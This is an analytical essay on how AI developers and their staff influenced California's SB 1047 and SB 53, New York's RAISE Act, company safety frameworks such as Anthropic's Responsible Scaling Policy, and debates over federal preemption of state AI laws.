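| Before harm, act only on a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it or an imminent catastrophe | Mostly: civil penalties need harm or an imminent threat, but a court can order compliance with the whole bill |
| After a catastrophe, make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly: the division is gone, but an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
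| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and models | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | No |
| Ask for less exact and repeatable descriptions of tests | Partly: developers record tests before release, not before training, but others must be able to repeat them |
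| Make sure the bill does not block outside testing of an untested model | Apparently: the duties before release exempt "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yes |
| Exclude military and intelligence work from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all clause | No, except that the duties give way if they conflict with a federal contract |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Yes, but the attorney general may see the full version |
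| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Partly: contractors may use the developer's reporting channel |
| Treat an adapted model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, with no percentage |
| Require secure storage of a dangerous model, not its deletion | In effect: the bill no longer names deletion as a remedy |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No |

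On this reading, the legislature granted five requests, partly granted, or appears to have granted, six others, and refused four. The most visible change, the removal of the Frontier Model Division, was incomplete. The state's Government Operations Agency would now update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors. The board that was to oversee the division remained, and grew from five members to nine.

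In one respect, the final bill was more lenient than Anthropic had asked for. Dempsey wanted the state to be able to act before any harm occurred if a developer failed to publish a protocol. Under the final bill, that developer might face a court order, but it would owe no civil penalty for the failure until harm or an imminent threat followed. The audit rules became stricter. The June version would have required audits from 2028, and the final version from 2026. The August amendments also made the state's rules for auditors binding and the audit reports public. Dempsey had requested none of these changes to the audit rules in his letter.

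Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". The best evidence that Anthropic influenced the rest of the changes is the wording on reasonable care. Dempsey asked that the quality of a company's protocol be a factor in deciding whether it had exercised reasonable care, and the first factor in the final bill is "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol". Anthropic's influence on the other changes is less certain. In June, a month before Dempsey wrote, Wiener had already promised the Assembly committee further work on enforcement, whistleblowers and the structure of the board. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator and many Californian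 start-ups had also attacked the bill, and Calvin attributed the end of uniform pricing to feedback from companies large and small.

### Was Amodei's letter support?

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted (Anthropic, 2024). He described it as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this.

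Amodei thought companies like his could manage the burden of compliance. He valued the requirement that developers adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, because some still had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He also expected that tying liability to these protocols would lead companies to invest in safety research.

Amodei's remaining concerns were mostly about how officials might use their powers. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", under rules written by the Government Operations Agency, and he feared this could bring back pre-harm enforcement. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. The bill also kept the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. He considered these burdens manageable if the state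 used its powers judiciously.

Journalists disagreed about whether the letter meant that Anthropic supported the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* stated that it did, while Fortune (2024) reported that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill. Fortune was right about the formal position. Dempsey's letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line, whereas Amodei's had only the bill's number and its author's name. Still, Amodei's estimate of the bill's costs and benefits would have given the governor reason to sign if he believed it.

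Anthropic's staff may have turned a bill that their employer rejected into one that it could accept, or they may have weakened the bill, after which the company withheld the endorsement that Wiener might have expected in return.

Anthropic went from refusing support to mild approval in four weeks, which fits the first reading. But the bill had changed, and there is no sign that the company's executives had changed their minds about regulation. Amodei had helped to write the company's framework and had warned the Senate about catastrophic risk before SB 1047 existed. The bill would have imposed on competitors something like the policy that Anthropic already followed, so the company also had a commercial reason to support it. The staff contributed a precise account of the terms their company would accept, in a form that legislators could use.

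The second reading is right about enforcement, since Zeff reported that the amended bill gave the state less power to hold AI labs to account. The Los Angeles Times (2024) noted that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. It is hard to confirm that the changes improved the bill's chances. The Senate had passed an earlier, stricter version by 32 votes to 1 and passed the final one by 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, so the concessions had not prevented opposition from growing.

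Anthropic broke no promise by withholding its support, because Wiener had not made all 15 changes. But Amodei had told Newsom that the risks were urgent, that Congress would probably not act in time and that the bill would probably do more good than harm, so declining to endorse it looks overcautious at best. That decision was probably not Dempsey's. He signed the letter that set the terms, but Amodei, the chief executive, signed the one that stopped short of an endorsement. Anthropic's government affairs staff made the bill less demanding and their employer more willing to accept it, though the second effect would have mattered more if Amodei had endorsed the amended bill.

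### OpenAI's opposition

OpenAI (2024) stated its opposition to the bill on the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Wiener that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, that the experts on them work for federal agencies, and that there would not be enough of these experts if states competed for them. Kwon added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He cited Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, two California Democrats in Congress who also opposed the bill.

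Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board, but his complaint was that a state would be in charge of them. He did not say that any particular duty was too heavy or ask for an amendment. Wiener could amend the bill's provisions but couldn't turn it into federal law, so the letter left the two sides nothing to negotiate.

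The argument for federal rules had some force, and Amodei accepted part of it, telling Newsom that in theory these risks might be best handled at the federal level. Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly in what they expected of Congress, or at least in what they were prepared to say about it. Kwon was "encouraged" by progress in Washington, where OpenAI had endorsed three bills. He said these would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and fund education. None of these measures would require developers to test their models. SB 1047 also made some allowance for Kwon's concern by requiring developers to consider guidance from federal institutes and by not applying where federal law preempted it.

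Kwon pointed to voluntary commitments and a presidential order but did not mention the federal licensing agency that Altman had proposed to Congress in 2023. So OpenAI was asking for less than its chief executive had the year before. A week earlier, Lovely (2024) had complained in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that the leaders of AI companies want regulation until someone tries to regulate them. That complaint fits OpenAI's position on SB 1047 better than Anthropic's.

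It is unclear what part OpenAI's staff played. Kwon thanked Wiener's office for several months of discussion, so the company's government affairs staff had probably been making its case since the spring. He did not list any changes they may have requested. No public document shows OpenAI's policy researchers arguing for or against the bill while they worked there.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill, in letters that The Markup (2024) quoted. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had opposed it earlier. The exception was xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, posted that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He argued that the state should regulate AI like any other technology that puts the public at risk. Musk could have reached that view without a policy department, so his endorsement is weak evidence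 of what xAI's staff wanted.

### Employees who disagreed with their employers

Some employees had already influenced the bill by going public. In early June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter arguing that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 opens by quoting three paragraphs of the letter. The committee then recommended wider protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener expanded that part of the bill. The Markup, which described this sequence, also mentioned other events of those weeks, including the break-up of a safety committee at OpenAI and a Vox report on the agreements OpenAI made departing staff sign. Those events may have influenced legislators as much as the letter did, but this is still a traceable case of AI developers'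 employees strengthening a binding rule.

A month later, Anthropic asked Wiener to narrow the same protections. Dempsey, its policy lead, feared that employees might leak trade secrets or disrupt companies for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. The legislature kept the broad version, so on this clause the employees who wrote in their own names were more successful than Dempsey.

Two former OpenAI employees answered Kwon on 23 August. William Saunders had been on the technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo signed as a former member of the policy staff. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely and honestly.

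They replied that the federal measures Kwon had cited did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. If Congress ever passed a suitable law, it could preempt California's. The bill's duties, they said, largely matched promises OpenAI had already made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, but the bill would also let the public see whether the company was keeping them. Kwon had warned that developers would leave the state, but they said moving a headquarters would not exempt a company, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU AI Act and had stayed in Europe.

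The comparison with Europe is fair, but the bill's provisions on audits and whistleblowers went well beyond a promise the public could monitor. A company may reasonably accept a practice while doubting that courts should enforce it. Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's because Anthropic had named its concerns and reconsidered once Wiener had addressed some of them. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but did not say which. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position, and again pointed to the federal bills it had endorsed.

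Kokotajlo's signature shows that someone who had studied policy for OpenAI wanted a binding rule that the company opposed. He had left before OpenAI took its position on the bill, so his signature does not show that he could influence the company.

On 9 September, after both houses had passed the bill, a larger group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote in support of it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put their number at around 120, and Tech.co put it at 113. The employees wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to take reasonable precautions.

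Thirty-seven of the signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They were a small share of the companies' workforces, but they took a greater risk than people who had already left, and some signatories stayed anonymous. None of the three companies dropped its opposition before Newsom decided.

Neither Axios nor Tech.co sorted the names by occupation, so it is unknown how many signatories held policy or governance posts. Of the six people they named between them, Kokotajlo had worked on policy, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI. The others were known mainly for technical work: Saunders, Jan Leike, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah. The letter is therefore good evidence that some technical staff wanted the law, but it shows little about their colleagues in policy. Olah's signature also means that an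 Anthropic co-founder publicly supported a bill on which the company had taken no formal side.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline.

In his veto message, excerpted in the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be equally or more dangerous, and that the bill might hold back innovation that served the public.

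Newsom's first objection, about small models, fit oddly with the lobbying. Amodei had reassured him that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies, and Wiener had raised the threshold for adapted models to protect open-source developers. A bill that addressed the objection would have had to cover many of the people who had complained loudest about SB 1047. Newsom's concern for innovation was closer to Kwon's letter. But Pelosi, Lofgren and the trade associations had made the same argument, and Pelosi had joined other members of Congress in urging a veto, so OpenAI's influence can't be separated from theirs.

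It is unclear whether a full endorsement from Anthropic would have saved the bill. Opponents could no longer have claimed that Musk's company was the only leading developer to back it formally. But Newsom vetoed the bill despite having Amodei's written opinion that the burden was feasible.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced an expert group to help the state develop guardrails for AI, led by Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. He also ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The group's recommendations became the basis of SB 53, which Wiener took through the legislature a year later.

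## Company safety frameworks, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Wiener's second bill on frontier AI, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after Newsom vetoed his first. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Several were already publishing one, because their governance staff had written frameworks before any law required them. These employees have no formal say over lobbying. Any influence they had on SB 53 came mostly through the frameworks, which legislators could copy.

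### From company policy to law

The idea came partly from outside the companies. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic, developed and pitched it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky (2026) recalls three aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that had publicly called a model unsafe without certain safeguards would hurry to build them, if only to avoid embarrassment. Governments would have tested practices to write into law. Companies and officials would also agree more closely on the risks. If politicians wanted strict rules, he hoped they would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum.

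Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and set the safeguards that each level required. If the company could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause. OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's policy may have encouraged both, as Anthropic (2026) says, but METR was also promoting the idea, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

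At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. The promise carried no penalty, and companies published only patchy evidence of keeping an earlier set of voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have guarded its weights well, but outsiders had no way to check.

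Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks when SB 53 added a penalty for non-compliance. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature describes publishing them as "an industry best practice", but finds that not all developers report consistently or fully enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did. They describe these documents as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

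Wiener's other sources for SB 53 included his earlier bill, SB 1047, and the transparency rules that Newsom's expert group recommended in June 2025. But SB 1047's duties had broadly matched what developers claimed to do, so company practice was a source for that bill too.

### What SB 53 requires

The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers' frameworks must describe, among other things, how they decide that a model is dangerous, what safeguards they then apply, how they use outside testers and how they protect unreleased weights. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on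 another reasonable schedule they set.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Parts of SB 53 are closer to what Anthropic requested in 2024 than SB 1047 was. SB 53 meets three of Hank Dempsey's requests that Wiener had refused or only partly granted: 15 days to report incidents, no identity checks on large buyers of computing power, and no whistleblower duties towards contractors. It also follows Dempsey's proposal that the state act before any harm occurs if a developer has no safety framework, ignores the one it has or lies about it.

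SB 53 omits the other half of Dempsey's scheme, under which a developer with a defective protocol would share liability for a catastrophe. The bill leaves liability to existing law, so a developer with a thin framework risks less than it would have under the bargain Anthropic offered in 2024. There is no evidence that Anthropic's staff asked for this omission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener narrowed the bill to address the concerns of its opponents, and Anthropic was not one of them.

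SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than SB 1047's. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits internal governance staff better than anyone else at a developer. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update them monthly on what it has done about their reports.

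### The same duty in a framework and in the law

The rule on changing a framework shows how close the law is to company practice. The left-hand column below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), though versions before SB 53 had much the same rule. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

| | Anthropic's framework, July 2026 | SB 53 |
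|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | All | Material ones |
| Approval | The board, after the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change and the Trust gives its view | None specified |
| Publication | On or before the day the change takes effect | Within 30 days |
| Explanation | A record of what differs | A justification |
| Enforcement | Internal reports by staff, and a yearly outside review of procedure | A civil penalty of up to $1 million |

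Anthropic's own rule is stricter than the law about timing and approval, but the law is stricter about reasons, and a company can't repeal it. Neither rule prevents a developer from weakening its framework.

Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal duties. In December 2025 it published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and was the first major developer to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic described the older policy as voluntary, a statement of best practice that may go beyond the law or differ from it. The state can therefore penalise the company for breaking the compliance framework, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary commitment.

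### Why the law was cheap to support

Anthropic gave SB 1047 mild approval, but not an endorsement, after the bill had changed substantially. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener's last major amendments. These removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

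Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Supporting it therefore committed Anthropic to little extra spending. A developer that already employs people to test models and write up the results can reuse their work, and the law accepts a system card, the report many developers publish with a new model, in place of a separate transparency report. A competitor without such staff would have to hire them. Anthropic also gave another reason for its support: without a law, developers might "dial back" their safety programmes to compete.

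SB 53 does more than write down what companies already did, though its new demands are modest. The Assembly committee's staff called it "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. But the law adds requirements for incident reports, summaries on internal models and a whistleblower channel. It also binds developers whose disclosures were poor, and Wang and colleagues found many of those.

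Anthropic did ask for the law to go further in some respects, by making developers give more detail about their tests and letting regulators update the rules. Wiener had just removed one such power to update the rules, which would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Anthropic did not ask him to restore the audits.

Having governance staff and a safety framework made the bill easier to support, but that cannot fully explain Anthropic's endorsement, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had both too. Anthropic is the only frontier developer in the committee's list of registered supporters. The deciding factor there may have been the views of executives who had wanted some regulation since at least 2023. The endorsement carries no individual's name, so it is unknown whether anyone on the staff had to argue for it.

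### OpenAI's letter and the trade associations

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 on the ground that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. A year later, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter of 11 August that did not mention SB 53 by name. He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state law once it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also wanted small developers exempt, and warned against an AI equivalent of California's environmental review law.

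Lehane had a reasonable point about duplication. A company that has written one safety report for Brussels gains little from writing a second for Sacramento, and a federal agency can run tests that need classified knowledge. But under his proposal, a developer could have met California's requirements just by signing either the Code or an agreement to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to the evaluations, so it would not have had to do anything further. And an agreement on national security testing does not oblige a developer to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers.

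The final law includes a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule that is at least as strict in place of California's incident reporting, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule but breaks it also breaks the state law. The clause does not cover the EU Code. Lehane's letter may have contributed to this clause, but legislators had their own reasons to prepare for a federal standard.

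Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote on X that the letter was misleading about SB 53 and about AI policy in general. He had already left the company, as Daniel Kokotajlo had when he wrote in support of SB 1047, so his criticism is not evidence of what researchers still at OpenAI thought or could do.

Anthropic is the only frontier developer named on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents, but the other developers' trade associations are also listed. The Chamber of Progress, which counts OpenAI among its partners, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered as "oppose unless amended". In a joint letter, they objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that the law should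 depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with powerful models.

Newsom's own expert group had also cautioned against revenue thresholds. But the objection to the threshold conflicted with Lehane's letter, because a law without one would place heavier duties on smaller developers. The legislature kept the threshold, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

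### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, in June 2025. It too required a safety framework and incident reports, but developers would have had 72 hours to report. Penalties could have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, at least ten times California's.

Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's advocacy, publicly criticised the RAISE Act that month, before the company had taken an official position. He thought the bill was too broad and feared that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations would endanger smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that he had written it to spare them. Gounardes had the stronger argument, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Associations representing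 Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also opposed the bill.

Clark's criticism suggests that a company with a good framework won't necessarily support every law based on frameworks. Anthropic already did most of what the RAISE Act required. The bills differed in how much a company could be fined for a mistake, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after Wiener had cut its fines to a tenth of the original amount. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after New York legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and to lower the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it, while continuing to call for a federal law.

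### The subpoenas to Encode

Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, was a sponsor of SB 53. On 10 October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's supporters, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). While the bill was still before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena for documents. OpenAI had issued it in its litigation with Elon Musk, and implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode. Calvin, who handed over no documents, said the subpoena also covered his communications about SB 53.

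Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, defended the company. In a post quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate's door*, he said OpenAI wanted to understand why Encode had sided with Musk in his challenge to the company's restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask about its funding but less reason to ask about a state bill.

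The subpoenas may have had little to do with SB 53. OpenAI also sent one to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported the bill but was better known for criticising OpenAI's restructuring. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the timing reflected upcoming decisions on the restructuring by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI whether Musk funded him if it had simply asked.

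Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied to Calvin publicly the same day. Achiam's job was to keep the company to its stated purpose. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that the subpoenas did not seem great and that OpenAI should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Senior employees rarely criticise their own company's legal tactics under their own names.

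Achiam's dissent could not have affected SB 53, which Newsom had signed 11 days earlier. There is no public sign that it led OpenAI to withdraw the subpoenas, and Kwon continued to defend them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler suspected that almost nobody at the company had known about them. If he was right, policy and governance staff had no chance to object beforehand, because the lawyers running a lawsuit did not have to consult them. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, later saw signs that OpenAI's attitude to regulation was shifting, which she attributed partly to dissent inside the company and partly to public anger about AI. Achiam's post may have contributed to that shift, but OpenAI changed its position on state bills in 2026, when much else had changed too.

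### Anthropic rewrites its framework

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Less than six months earlier, it had warned that developers might scale back their safety programmes. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection of model weights against theft by governments is now in the second category. The company also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

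Karnofsky, a member of Anthropic's internal governance staff, led the revision. He had joined the company full-time in January 2025 as an adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and he writes that he pushed for the change for about a year, partly because tests had failed to give clear answers. In May 2025 Anthropic had activated stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make biological or chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that a company pausing alone on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

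He also believed that the company could not achieve the next level of safeguards, which would have to withstand attacks by states, within two years unless it stopped development, possibly for years. According to Williams and Freund, this gave the staff assessing a model a perverse incentive to conclude that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could trigger a pause.

Critics mostly accepted that the old promise was unworkable but objected to Anthropic having made it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects their evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked a sceptic by pointing to the passage that committed the company to pausing. Some outsiders had doubted much earlier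 that the policy was binding. While OpenAI's framework was still in beta, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called Anthropic's presentation misleading, arguing that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the company would probably not choose one.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that a voluntary pause had never been a core aim. He conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The critics are more persuasive on this point, since employees who treat a promise as firm when it suits them can't fairly call it provisional later. But Karnofsky himself seems to have been consistent, and even Habryka said so.

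Replying in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger said that the policy had always depended on governments turning it into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. SB 53 was in force by then, but legislators had adopted only the less demanding part of the frameworks. Developers had to publish their thresholds and safeguards and follow what they published, but no American law required them to stop at a threshold, as the original policy had promised to do.

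SB 53 did not hinder the revision either. In December, Anthropic had written that the law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The policy it revised in February was separate from the document it had filed under the law. Even if they had been the same document, the company would only have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both at once.

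The new policy may give Anthropic's staff a stronger reason to press for regulation. It states that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic ever justifies releasing a model partly by the fact that competitors' models are also dangerous, and the industry's overall risk is high, its risk report must describe what it did to encourage "appropriate regulatory action". Williams and Freund argue that, if the problem is that no developer can realistically act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for binding rules than it has so far.

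### What other compliance staff gained from regulation

Karnofsky's account of how the old policy worked inside Anthropic has a parallel in research on privacy. Blocking dangerous requests to a model required work from many departments that had other priorities. The Responsible Scaling Officer met with them regularly and could point to a written commitment. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like that commitment.

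*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, describes how privacy officers gained similar influence from outside pressure. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers at American companies, whom specialists had identified as leaders. The officers said that two kinds of law had made executives listen to them. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices, a standard vague enough that companies needed an expert to interpret it. State laws required companies to tell customers when their data had leaked, which made failures public and embarrassing. The sample is small and the officers may have overstated their own importance, but their account explains why an employee might welcome a law that an employer dislikes.

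SB 53 resembles both kinds of law. Its incident reports work somewhat like breach notices, although the public sees them only in anonymous summaries. It also penalizes companies that break their own frameworks, much as the Commission punishes companies that break their published privacy policies. If the comparison holds, the law should strengthen the people who run the frameworks. But it could also weaken them, because a company's lawyers can lower the risk of a penalty by making the framework vaguer.

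Studies of responsible-AI teams, which work on problems such as bias in AI products, are less encouraging about what staff achieve without outside pressure. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies mostly acted after bad publicity or pressure from regulators, and that much of the work depended on individuals who did it on top of their official jobs. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that these employees struggled against launch deadlines and frequent reorganisations, and took personal risks when they raised concerns, which is consistent with Achiam's remark about his career.

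These studies suggest that internal governance staff have a professional interest in binding rules, because a legal duty gives them an argument that a product manager can't dismiss. Karnofsky credited Anthropic's old policy with forcing work that would not otherwise have happened. But he also found that rigid commitments diverted safety-minded colleagues from more important problems, and he spent a year persuading the company to loosen them.

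## Federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 to mid-2026

SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind developers unless Congress overrides them. While the states were still writing these laws, developers' government affairs staff were already in Washington, where most asked for federal law to override state AI rules, but Anthropic's staff asked Congress not to do this.

Congress normally replaces the state laws it preempts with national rules, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, it had never really overridden state laws without replacing them. A federal version of SB 53 would still require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they would answer to one regulator. If Congress blocked SB 53 without replacing it, they could stop publishing the framework.

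Supporters of preemption mostly argued that a patchwork of state laws would place conflicting demands on companies. When the Obsolete writer asked on X for state AI laws that contradicted each other, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute answered that state legislation used 57 definitions of AI. Checking a product against 57 definitions costs money, which small companies can least afford. But a company can usually comply everywhere by following the strictest law, so the argument supports having a single set of rules better than it supports having none.

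### OpenAI's offer to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI strategy and received more than 8,700, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. In OpenAI's reply of 13 March, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a remodelled US AI Safety Institute. The government would offer testing facilities and share classified intelligence about threats. In return for taking part, companies would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

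Lehane presented the bargain as relief from the 781 AI bills state legislators had proposed that year, but the preemption he specified covered only frontier model security. He argued that state laws would help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also said in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) that state laws treated AI like social media when it was more like electricity.

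The bargain favoured the companies. If a developer joined the scheme and federal testers then found that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would already be protected from state law, and nothing in Lehane's proposal obliged it to delay the release. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. A developer that refused to join would have remained subject to state law, which gave developers some incentive to be tested but not to act on the results.

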